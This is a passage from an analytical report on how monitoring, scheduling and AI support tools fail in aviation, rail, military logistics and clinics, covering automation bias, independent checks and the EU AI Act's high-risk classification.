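Another Bond helicopter, G-REDN, had two faulty gearboxes in under a year. In July 2010, mechanics found particles on all three of its detectors during a routine inspection, and the workshop traced them to failing bearings in an accessory drive. The replacement gearbox shed a few small particles in March 2011. Mechanics watched it closely for 25 flying hours, found no more and returned to normal inspections. During a routine inspection on April 27, they found three more particles, 87 flying hours after they had found the first. One planet gear in the gearbox had five damaged patches,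 the largest covering 20 square millimetres.

In both cases HUMS recorded no particle warning and the cockpit light stayed off. A person looking at a magnet found the fault, which is good evidence for keeping simple manual inspections when new monitoring is added. The second case also shows why these inspections have to continue after a period of close monitoring ends.

Between 2001 and 2016, Airbus Helicopters recorded 29 cases of surface damage in the bearings of these planet gears on the two helicopter types. Fewer than 10 percent of the gears reached their planned life, because workshops rejected the rest for dents, corrosion, pitting and other reasons. Inspections kept many worn gears out of service.

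The number of faults that inspections catch doesn't show how many they miss. Airbus Helicopters did not routinely examine the rejected gears and did not cut open any that were scrapped, so nobody knew whether any had cracks under the surface. It had concluded that surface damage to these gears would not endanger a flight. Jarvis and Sleight found that a gear removed in 2005 did contain such a crack, which a laboratory had missed. If the laboratory had found it, the manufacturer might have acted four years before G-REDL crashed.

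### East Palestine and the bearing that heated too quickly

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, several carrying hazardous chemicals. Three trackside detectors had measured the bearing's temperature as the train passed.

| Detector | Bearing temperature above the surrounding air | Response |
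|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 38°F | None |
| Salem, about 10 miles later | 103°F | Low-priority alert to railway staff, none to the crew |
| East Palestine, about 20 miles later | 253°F | Alarm telling the crew to stop |

Norfolk Southern's rules required the crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was between 170°F and 200°F hotter than the air, and to remove the car from the train if the difference was more than 200°F. The reading at Salem was 103°F above air temperature, below the lower limit. By the time the crew heard the alarm at East Palestine, they could not stop the train before the axle failed.

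The NTSB concluded that the Salem alert did not reflect the true condition of the bearing. Such detectors scan the outside of a bearing, so they are likely to give misleadingly low temperatures when it is failing inside. The NTSB also blamed the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors. Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Accident Report on NS Derailment* reports that the Federal Railroad Administration criticised the same procedures and the inadequate staffing for relaying the detectors' findings.

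A rule based on the rate of heating might have done better, since the reading had risen by 65°F in ten miles. A program could learn such a rule from past readings and adjust it for weather and load. But it would also stop some trains with sound bearings, and it would rely on the same misleading surface temperature. American railways later agreed to stop any train with a reading above 170°F and to place more detectors along their tracks. The 170°F rule would not have stopped this train at Salem, but a detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine might have.

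### Experiments on people who receive automated advice

In these accidents, people mostly had too little information or misread it. Automation bias differs because the people affected have the information they need. Experiments can measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that was meant to report events they needed to respond to. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59 percent of the time, while students without the aid responded to the same events 97 percent of the time. The aid also recommended some actions that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed about two-thirds of these recommendations.

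Students may not behave like trained staff, but automation bias also affects professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
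|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but after a wrong suggestion even the best group of radiologists was wrong 54 percent of the time, and the worst group 80 percent. The earlier example of two checks assumed that inspectors would overlook 60 percent of the faults a model had missed, and these error rates suggest that this was not too high. The comparison is rough, because grading an X-ray is a different task from finding a crack, and the figures don't show how the radiologists would have graded those 12 images without a suggestion.

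Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations, which were correct in all six cases for one group and contained errors in three for the other. The first group scored 85 percent on average and the second scored 73 percent. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points, despite the training.

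None of these experiments involved maintenance staff. Mechanics may find wrong advice easier to reject because they can often measure the part, but harder if they are working outdoors at night on an aircraft due to leave in the morning.

### Checking an answer from a manual-search tool

Suppose a mechanic asks a language model for the torque of an engine-mount bolt, and an inspector has to confirm the figure. The quickest way is to ask the same tool, but a matching answer is very weak evidence that the figure is right, because both answers come from the same stored manuals and search method.

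How useful a check is depends on the error. The tool may find the right page but misstate its contents, for example by giving the figure for a neighbouring bolt. It may find a page for another version of the aircraft, or search an out-of-date copy of the manual.

| How the inspector checks | Misstated page | Wrong page | Out-of-date manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same tool again | Sometimes catches it | Rarely | No |
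| Reads the page the tool displays | Yes | Only if the mismatch is visible | Only if the page shows its revision date |
| Finds the page in the current approved manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A second tool helps catch misstatements and bad searches, but not an out-of-date manual if both tools use the same stored copy. For work on a cabin light, reading the page the tool displays is probably enough, but for an engine mount, the inspector should find the page without the tool's help.

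A correct answer can also be incomplete. In its email to Bond, Eurocopter named a task card that did apply to the particle but left out the preceding procedure, which required staff to open the module. An inspector who read only the card would have found it accurate. Neither the email nor the manual involved AI, but a search tool could easily make the same mistake by returning step four of a job without the warning in step one.

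### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of a model when whatever makes the model miss a fault does not also make the check miss it. Giving the job to a different person isn't enough, because the check also needs its own data and enough time, and the person doing it needs the authority to stop the work and some knowledge of what the model cannot detect.

LN-OJF's six detector inspections were good, but they repeated one check, because all of them depended on metal reaching a magnet. Laboratory analysis of the oil would have added different data, since it can find particles too small for a magnetic plug to catch. The manufacturer stopped supporting oil analysis for its helicopters in 1986. It acknowledged that the analysis found some failures early, but considered the ordinary warnings sufficient for safety and complained of extra costs and unjustified gearbox removals. After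 the Brunei crash, which killed 12 people, a review of the oil samples showed that they could have given timely warning. After the G-REDL crash, Jarvis and Sleight recommended adding a method such as oil analysis, and Airbus Helicopters replied that the magnetic plugs and detectors were sufficient. Nobody knows whether oil samples would have saved LN-OJF, because its gear shed so little metal.

Checks can miss faults when they come too late or when reviewers have too little time. G-REDL took off again on March 25 before anyone had read the card from its previous flights, so that download could not have kept it on the ground. HUMS also measured the planet gears and their bearings only every 30 to 45 minutes of steady flight, far too rarely to catch a fault in the last few minutes before failure. A planner who uses AI to schedule inspections has to compare the time between checks with the time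 a fault takes to become dangerous. An inspector with 40 recommendations to approve in an hour has 90 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to find a page in a manual or open a panel.

Authority to stop the work seems the easiest condition to meet, and Bond's engineers officially had it because their company was approved to judge the gearbox without asking the manufacturer. In practice, they relied on an email from the manufacturer, but its writer had misunderstood where the particle came from. An AI recommendation could have the same influence on a mechanic who formally makes the decision. One remedy is to require written evidence from whoever cancels a precaution. Bond's staff would then have had to record what showed the gearbox to be sound, and might have noticed that nobody had opened the module.

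The model's limits are harder to teach because the developers may not know them either. Before 2016 nobody had established that the chip detectors caught only 12 percent of the particles. The limits of G-REDL's alert display were easier to discover, but Bond did not issue instructions about them until September 2010, after the same fault had turned up on G-REDN. Bond told staff to compare the start and stop times of each recording and, if they were identical, to check the detectors by hand because the screen might be hiding alerts.

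A planner who sees no alert for a gearbox needs to know whether the model examined good data and found no fault, received no data, or has never been tested on that kind of fault. An AI tool should show which of these applies by default, but many displays would use the same green symbol for all three.

An organisation can test its human checks by inserting known errors. Airport security does this with software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener they were not real. A maintenance organisation could likewise mix wrong recommendations into a model's output and count how many the inspectors reject. It would have to plant enough errors to measure the rejection rate, and remove every one before the aircraft flew. The test might still overstate how many errors inspectors normally catch, because those who know about it may work more carefully.

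## How logistics and scheduling errors reach operations

A wrong figure on a load sheet, a shortage of parts or a crew that has worked too long can affect an operation, just as poor maintenance can. In the best-documented cases the software followed fixed rules, except for the models that clinics use to predict missed appointments, which learn from past data. Many of these failures cancelled or delayed services without injuring anybody, so they call for different precautions from those for a cracked gear.

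### A load sheet that counted women as children

On July 21, 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 with 187 passengers took off from Birmingham, England, for Palma de Mallorca. It weighed 1,244 kg more than its load sheet showed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the error to check-in software that used no AI. According to the AAIB's *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), the airline had just upgraded its reservation system, and the programmers worked in a country where "Miss" means a girl and "Ms" a woman. The system therefore gave women titled "Miss" a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. This happened to 38 women on the flight. (At 34 kg each, the shortfall would be 1,292 kg, so one of the AAIB's two figures is probably slightly off.)

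The pilots had a chance to catch the mistake. Their flight plan predicted a take-off weight 1,606 kg higher than the load sheet's, and 29 children where the load sheet listed 65. They discussed both differences, but the captain thought 65 children was high but plausible because he had seen passengers change their trips at short notice before the airline's pandemic shutdown. Each pilot then calculated the take-off settings separately, which catches typing errors, but both used the same wrong weight.

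The settings depend on the weight and the wind. N1 is the speed of an engine's fan as a percentage of a reference speed.

| Weight used | Wind assumed | Thrust setting (N1) |
|---|---|---|
| Load sheet (what the pilots set) | 5-knot tailwind | 88.3% |
| True weight | 5-knot tailwind | 88.9% |
| True weight | Calm | 88.2% |

The take-off speeds were also one knot too low. The air was calm, but the pilots had assumed a tailwind as a precaution because the wind was light and variable. The extra thrust this required happened to cover the weight error with 0.1 percentage points to spare, and the AAIB concluded that the aircraft had operated safely. If the thrust needed rises in proportion to weight, about six more women titled "Miss" would have used up that margin. Even then, a crash would have been unlikely because take-off calculations also allow for an engine failure.

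The airline already knew about the fault. On July 10, on the first flight after the upgrade, a dispatcher spotted a woman listed as a child, and a check found two more. The three errors totaled only about 100 kg, and nobody filed a safety report. Staff began correcting titles by hand every day. On July 17 the programmers added a tool that automatically changed "Miss" to "Ms", but only for passengers who had not yet checked in. The staff who made the corrections did not work that weekend, and online check-in for the Tuesday flight opened early on Monday. A programmer was also modifying the tool that day, which may have stopped it working. On Tuesday, three of the airline's flights left with wrong load sheets.

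Before the launch, staff discussed passenger titles in training meetings and tested the system, but no test linked a title to a weight. The reservation system supplied a figure that pilots use to set engine thrust, although people think of such systems as customer service. The case is a good reason to grade software by how people use its output.

It also shows what to test in an AI model that estimates weights. Suppose a model is typically wrong by 10 kg per passenger. If the errors are random and independent, most of them cancel out, and the total for 187 passengers is typically wrong by about 10 × √187, or 137 kg. If the model underestimates everyone by 10 kg, the total is 1,870 kg too low. The typical error per passenger is the same in both cases, so a tester has to check the totals for whole flights, including unusual ones such as a school trip or a women's sports tour.

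Human mistakes with load data have done more damage. In 2018 the pilots of another 737 at Birmingham calculated their take-off using the aircraft's weight without fuel, and did not cross-check the result. According to the AAIB, the tail struck the runway and they flew on to their destination, where the damage was found. In Malta in 2017, nobody told the agent preparing a load sheet where the passengers were sitting, so the agent assumed they were evenly spread. Most were towards the front, and the AAIB reports that the pilot had to pull the controls back much further than normal to raise the nose.

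### F-35 parts without records

Errors in a part's records can stay hidden for much longer than errors in an aircraft's weight. Some parts of the F-35, an American fighter jet, have an electronic logbook that records their history and remaining flying hours. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, must deliver spare parts with their logbooks, and mechanics then track the hours in a central logistics system called ALIS. ALIS is a large collection of ordinary databases and applications, and the audits of it do not concern machine-learning models.

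The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019) found that many parts arrived without a usable logbook.

| Base | Period | Parts delivered | Parts without a logbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke | June 2018 | 263 | 213 (81%) |
| Hill | September 17–30, 2018 | 74 | 59 (80%) |
| Beaufort | September 2017 | 132 | 58 (44%) |

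The programme's own rules barred such parts from aircraft. But when no properly documented part was available, commanders at Luke and Hill let designated staff use their professional judgement and fit one anyway. Staff counted the part's hours by hand. At Luke, they used a whiteboard to track a survival kit for a pilot's seat. The auditors called the hand counts a "life and safety concern", because a mistake could leave a part in use past its limit. If someone copied 84 hours as 48, for example, the part would stay in service 36 hours too long and the logistics system would show nothing wrong.

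The workaround also made the fleet look healthier than it was. On one day in July 2018, 20 of the 22 jets in a unit at Luke had a total of 172 such problems, and the base reported all 20 as available. Lockheed Martin earned fees partly for availability. A manager who looked only at availability would have had no reason to worry about the records.

The opposite error was also common. For *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited five F-35 bases. Staff at all five said bad records often made ALIS signal that a sound aircraft should stay on the ground. Over six months, one base had between 0 and 400 record problems a week. Its leaders commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 records that ALIS treated as reasons to ground it. Staff warned that people who kept ignoring such alerts could also ignore a genuine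 one.

The two audits measured harm in lost flying and wasted labour, and neither describes a crash caused by a wrong record. One base lost 9,262 flight hours in a year, 9 percent of the possible total, mainly because of missing and inaccurate part records. Another base estimated that staff spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what the system should have recorded.

GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon measure how well ALIS performed. According to GAO, the Pentagon documented a process for this only in April 2026, when the system was already called ODIN. The process includes targets for the system in actual operations and measures its effect on the fleet.

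### Ordering too few parts

A small error in an AI's forecast of spare parts can make shortages much more likely, even though forecasting looks like the safest job for AI because it does not put faulty parts on aircraft. Suppose a base expects 10 failures of a part in a month and stocks 14. If failures occur at random, the chance of needing more than 14 is about 8 percent. If the true average is 13 failures, the chance rises to about 32 percent. A forecast less than a quarter too low therefore makes a shortage about four times as likely.

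The F-35 programme is a large-scale example of supply errors reaching operations, though its planners were not relying on AI. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. The programme office partly blamed a shortage caused by years of underestimating how many parts the fleet needed. Staff had also waited until parts ran out before ordering more, instead of using their data to predict the best time to order. Slow repairs, corrosion and software delays on new aircraft also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the decline better forecasts would have prevented.

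The office now plans to improve its modelling of spare parts, set new rules for sharing them out and spend about $7.3 billion on parts and repair materials. Machine learning might well improve the forecasts. But when a forecast is too low, the shortage appears years later, after planners have placed the orders and factories have set their capacity.

Parts shortages can indirectly cause safety problems. The commanders at Luke and Hill allowed parts without logbooks because they had no others. A planner evaluating a parts-ordering model should ask what mechanics will do when a part is out of stock. A bad forecast costs money and reduces flying time if the rules firmly ground the aircraft, but if mechanics can improvise, it can also lead to an aircraft flying with a poorly documented part.

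### Who gets the overbooked appointment

Hospitals and clinics use learned models to decide who waits for a scarce resource. A model predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and the clinic books two people into the same slot when one of them probably won't come. *Decision analysis framework for predicting no-shows to appointments using machine learning algorithms* cites a study in which overbooking based on such predictions cut patients' waiting time by at least 6 percent and staff overtime by 27 percent.

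Suppose two patients each have a 40 percent chance of missing an appointment. If a clinic books them into the same slot, both will turn up 36 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two patients who each have a 10 percent chance of missing theirs. Software that minimises total waiting will therefore double-book the first pair. A patient from that pair who turns up then has a 60 percent chance of having to share the slot, while the more reliable patients each get their own.

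In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed appointments more often than others. State-of-the-art scheduling methods disproportionately put Black patients into or right after overbooked slots, and in the study's data they waited about 30 percent longer than other patients. This can happen even when the predictions are accurate, because the software treats a reliable patient as a likely absentee if that patient shares characteristics with people who have missed appointments.

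The researchers then changed the software to minimise the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, instead of everyone's combined waiting time. This removed the gap at a similar cost. Methods that ignored race did not achieve both fairness and efficiency, so a clinic cannot assume that deleting race from the data will solve the problem.

The predictions can also be poor. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from Epic, a maker of medical-record software, that more than 142 health organisations use. The study covered 92,457 patients at 12 clinics in north Texas, where patients missed 23 percent of appointments. The model's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. It overestimated the risk for patients it rated high-risk and underestimated it for those it rated low-risk.

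Among Black patients, the model predicted about 14 percent fewer missed appointments than happened. Who this harms depends on how the clinic uses the score. If staff phone high-risk patients to remind them, some Black patients who needed a call will not get one. If staff overbook high-risk patients, the error would put fewer Black patients into shared slots. Agovi and colleagues tested the first version of the model for outreach and found a modest benefit at some settings. The benefit disappeared when they used the definition of a missed appointment from Epic's second version.

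Developers still disagree about how clinics should use no-show predictions. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* promotes "strategic double booking" at children's clinics and reports an AUROC of 0.90 for telehealth appointments. In *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026) found that about 60 percent of missed appointments fell within the 20 percent of visits their models rated riskiest. They want clinics to use such scores for supportive outreach, with safeguards for fairness. A wrong score would then lead to an unnecessary phone call, while overbooking based on a wrong score can make patients wait.

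### Southwest's crews in December 2022

A scheduling failure can also stop most of an airline's flights. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers. Fortune (2023) put the breakdown's cost to Southwest at more than $1.1 billion. The airline's scheduling programs searched for workable plans under set rules, and neither Southwest nor its pilots' union described them to the Senate as learning from data.

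In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), explained to a Senate committee how a storm became a crew-scheduling problem. Severe cold shut down most of the airline's flying at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews begin and end their duties. Crews usually work three-day trips around the country, so a crew that cannot start its first flight leaves later ones without staff. By December 24, Southwest was cancelling flights at short notice faster than schedulers could update the crews' assignments. The software kept running, but it could not reassign crews using outdated records.

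In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the union's president, Murray (2023), blamed how Southwest's programs worked together. One rearranged aircraft and passengers with little regard for crews, while another assigned crews and could conflict with the first. Other airlines used the same crew program through the storm without trouble. Southwest flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition them, and between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. He said very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer when they were cancelled.

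Southwest's leaders gave different accounts of the software's role. Watterson told staff on December 26 that the technology could not match crews with aircraft. In February the chief executive, Bob Jordan, said that "it wasn't a technology event", explaining that the programs were working on problems already in the past. These accounts are compatible if the programs worked as designed but were not designed for a backlog of that size. Southwest had some warning, since storms in October 2021 had led to more than 2,200 cancellations in a similar way and Murray had predicted "a complete meltdown" on a podcast in November 2022.

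The official findings do not settle the question. The U.S. Department of Transportation fined Southwest for poor customer service, late flight notices and slow refunds, all breaches of consumer law. It closed a separate inquiry into unrealistic scheduling without making a finding. Its *Consent Order* (2025) cancelled the last $11 million of the fine to credit Southwest for spending $112.4 million on its operations centre, including programs that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The airline had risen from sixth to third among the ten largest for punctuality, and from eighth to third for completing its flights. Those rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they are weak evidence of how well the new programs would work in another such storm.

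### When disruption becomes dangerous

An airline that cannot find a crew usually cancels the flight. Passengers lose money and miss events they planned to attend, but they are not exposed to the risk of a crash. Most scheduling failures are similarly disruptive but not dangerous, and a regulator that treated every late train or cancelled clinic as a safety event would have little time for other work.

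Efforts to recover can be more dangerous than the cancellations. Murray's union estimated that more than 1,000 pilots, about a tenth of its members, were on duty for over 15 hours at some point during the breakdown. Some spent nights on duty waiting for new assignments, and many had no hotel room. The union negotiates the pilots' contract, so it had reasons to criticise management. Time on duty also includes time not spent flying. The union says that more pilots called in too tired to fly, which worked as a safety check but probably caused more cancellations. Watterson said the airline never compromised on safety. The Department of Transportation investigated passengers' rights, so the lack of findings on fatigue doesn't support either account.

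Fatigue software generally estimates how alert people will be from their chances to sleep, the time they have been awake and the hour of the day. Planners can use the estimate to avoid a roster that complies with the limits on working hours but puts a tired crew on a dawn landing. The estimate depends on an accurate record of where people have been. Southwest lost track of some of its crews, and a program working from the published roster would have counted pilots as having slept overnight when they were still sitting at an airport.

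An airline can ground an aircraft when its schedule fails, but a hospital can't stop caring for the patients already in bed. Suppose a model forecasts 30 patients on a ward and the hospital schedules six nurses, or one for every five patients. If 36 patients arrive, each nurse has six. The hospital can call in more nurses, but they may be coming off another shift. The forecasting error directly reduces the time nurses have for each patient, and a nurse with too many patients may notice too late that one is getting worse. Staffing software should therefore get a higher risk grade than most airline scheduling software, even if the two use the same method.

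Delayed appointments fall somewhere between the two. A longer wait for a routine check-up is unfair if it falls on one group, but it is rarely dangerous. For some patients, however, the appointment is the start of treatment. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* concerns a Toronto children's hospital that schedules about 3,000 scans a month. It notes that long waits can discourage patients from coming back and that delayed follow-up can lead to complications. Overbooking could then lead to more overbooking, because patients who wait longer would miss more appointments, the model would raise their no-show scores, and the clinic would overbook them more often.

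### How soon each error shows itself

| Error | Learned model in the cases above? | When somebody is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight on a load sheet | No | Before or during take-off |
| Missing part record | No | On delivery |
| Wrong hours in a part record | No | Perhaps not until the part fails |
| Too few spare parts ordered | No | Months or years later |
| Crew records out of date | No | Within a day or two |
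| One group given worse appointments | Yes | When somebody compares waiting times by group |

Load errors have to be caught before departure, because a later audit would come too late. TUI's rules already required a new load sheet for last-minute changes above 500 kg. A similar limit on the difference between the flight plan and the load sheet would have stopped G-TAWG. However, the captain said such differences were common, so the limit would also have delayed many correct flights. A check on the number of children would probably have raised fewer false alarms, because the load sheet listed 65, more than twice the 29 expected.

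TUI's staff spotted the fault on the first day, but it still affected three flights eleven days later. The first cases were small, nobody filed a safety report, and the correction depended on people who were off at the weekend. An organisation that relies on fast feedback instead of strict approval has to make sure that, at any hour, the feedback reaches someone who can stop the system.

Simulating a week of heavy cancellations is a useful test of crew scheduling software, because software that copes with 50 cancellations can fail at 2,000 if people cannot update its records fast enough. Southwest has since improved the dashboard that alerts managers as they approach set limits, and arranged for extra staff to step in at the first sign of a backlog. The union asked for full-scale simulations with frontline employees, which would also show whether staff could enter changes fast enough.

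Errors that build up slowly need regular scheduled checks, because no event will prompt one. A military unit can pull a sample of parts each month and compare each part's recorded hours with the flights it has made. A clinic can compare waiting times between groups of patients. Its receptionists may miss a difference between groups because they see late appointments one at a time, and each has an ordinary explanation.

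## Whether current laws cover support AI

US law exempts hospital appointment software from medical device rules based on its function, regardless of how much harm a mistake could cause. The European Union's AI Act can treat planning software as a safety system if its failure would endanger people. Most laws relevant to support AI consider both a system's function and the harm it could cause, and most AI-specific duties have not yet taken effect.

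### Two ways to be a safety component

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Their developers must assess risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documents and design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that certain EU laws regulate and that needs an outside assessment before sale, or if it is such a product itself. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III.

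The Act treats a component as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure may endanger people or property. The first test depends on what the developer intends the component to do, but the second applies regardless of intent.

Support AI could meet both tests. The European Commission counts detecting worn parts as a safety function when their failure could hurt someone. Under the second test, the Commission treats missed detections, false alarms and a gradual loss of accuracy as failures. A system endangers people if, for example, it causes a product to "remain in an unsafe state". The corrosion model does this when it postpones an inspection and so keeps the thinning fitting in service.

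The Commission gives the example of a household gas appliance that uses AI to adjust the burner and save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide or a fire. The danger has to be more than theoretical.

### What changed in July 2026

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like efficiency, automation or user assistance. Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

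The narrowing therefore mostly affects the test of intention. A developer can't avoid the rules by selling a crack-detection model as a way to cut costs if a missed crack could kill someone. But Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety and not property, so a cost-saving model whose failure would only wreck equipment seems to fall outside the rules.

Legislators wrote in the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, that the old definition was too unclear for developers to apply. They feared it would class more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified. Parliament passed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face the high-risk duties if a failure poses no safety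 risk.

The amendment also postponed the start of those duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for safety components of products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the developer significantly changes its design, and the developer can keep selling unchanged copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The recital on this exemption does not mention retraining on new data, which is how many failure-prediction models change.

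### Pipelines, roads and power grids

Annex III lists safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's definition of a safety component is the same here, but the European Commission reads it much more narrowly, excluding systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" and do not themselves directly protect the infrastructure.

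Its treatment of maintenance is hard to follow. Its list of safety functions includes detecting the need for maintenance when skipping that maintenance would directly put people at risk. Yet its examples of systems that are not high-risk include predictive maintenance for roads and for gas pipelines. Its reasons are that the road tool is one precaution among several and that the pipeline's other safety systems keep working independently.

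This is the layered-checks argument, and it has the same weakness. The developer classifies a system by its intended purpose before selling it. If a pipeline operator later halves its inspections because the model covers every kilometre, the reason for the low classification no longer applies.

The Act partly deals with this. Anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the developer's duties. Since July, the original developer must then supply technical documents, describe known ways in which the system fails and give access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the manual could leave the pipeline operator responsible for a model it cannot examine.

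The Commission's reasoning about extra precautions is inconsistent too. It classes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, comparing it to an emergency button, although staff could manage the bridge without it. The predictive maintenance tool is also an addition to other safeguards, but the Commission gives this as a reason not to class it as high-risk.

For electricity, the European Commission does not class a tool that warns a grid's control centre of coming outages as high-risk, partly because a wrong warning does not create an outage. This reasoning holds for false alarms but does not cover outages the tool fails to detect. The Commission also excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a malfunction "can affect grid stability". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann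 FitzGerald, notes that detecting anomalies to monitor critical functions such as shutdown procedures is high-risk.

Even a clear safety component is covered only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The same leak-detection software could be classified as high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

These guidelines are a draft written before the July amendment took effect. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what the Act means.

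### Rosters and the exemption for small tasks

Annex III also covers AI that manages workers, including AI that allocates tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a high-risk scheduler that a retail or logistics company uses to rank workers by punctuality, missed shifts, offers declined and customer ratings. The best-ranked workers get the most important shifts, and the others may get fewer shifts and lower pay.

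A program that builds rosters only from qualifications and availability would probably fall outside the entry, which is meant to protect workers from unfair treatment. Software that left a hangar short of inspectors every weekend might not be subject to the high-risk duties, as long as it did not use data on how individual mechanics behaved.

Article 6(3) lets a developer exempt a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs:

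- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as matching calendars to book job interviews.
- It improves work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished promotion report.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by compiling attendance records into a monthly report.

To use the exemption, the developer must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them using their personal data.

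The Commission interprets the fourth job, preparatory work, strictly. A failure prediction nearly always comes before somebody's decision, but to be exempt it must also not materially influence that decision. A developer cannot exempt a system just by requiring a person to approve its output, or by splitting it into small pieces and exempting each one. A model whose forecast determines which valve gets inspected would probably not qualify. The exemption also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so the developer of a safety component for a lift cannot claim it.

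### Aviation's separate route

The EU AI Act can classify an aircraft's safety component as high-risk, but most of the Act's duties do not then apply. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Legislators did this to avoid interfering with aviation's existing certification and enforcement system.

The instruction originally covered rules on airworthiness, which include maintenance, and on air traffic management and drones. The July amendment extended it to air operations, crews, airports and air traffic controllers. The recital calls this a technical correction, but load calculation is part of air operations, so the instruction did not cover it until July. "Take into account" is also a weaker requirement than "apply", and these provisions set no deadline for new aviation rules.

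Factory machinery moved to the same kind of arrangement in July, because legislators wanted to remove overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law. For machinery, however, they required the Commission to write matching requirements that apply by August 2, 2028.

Suppose a developer sells one wear-prediction model for four kinds of equipment, and a missed detection could kill someone with any of them. If the model counts as part of the product and the product needs an outside assessment, the legal duties depend on the industry.

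| Equipment | Source of the AI duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | AI Act itself | August 2, 2028 |
| Factory machine | Machinery law, with matching requirements | By August 2, 2028 |
| Aircraft | Aviation law, taking the AI Act into account | No date set |
| Gas pipeline, where Annex III applies | None, under the draft guidelines | None |

EASA is writing rules for AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (EASA's Levels 1 and 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

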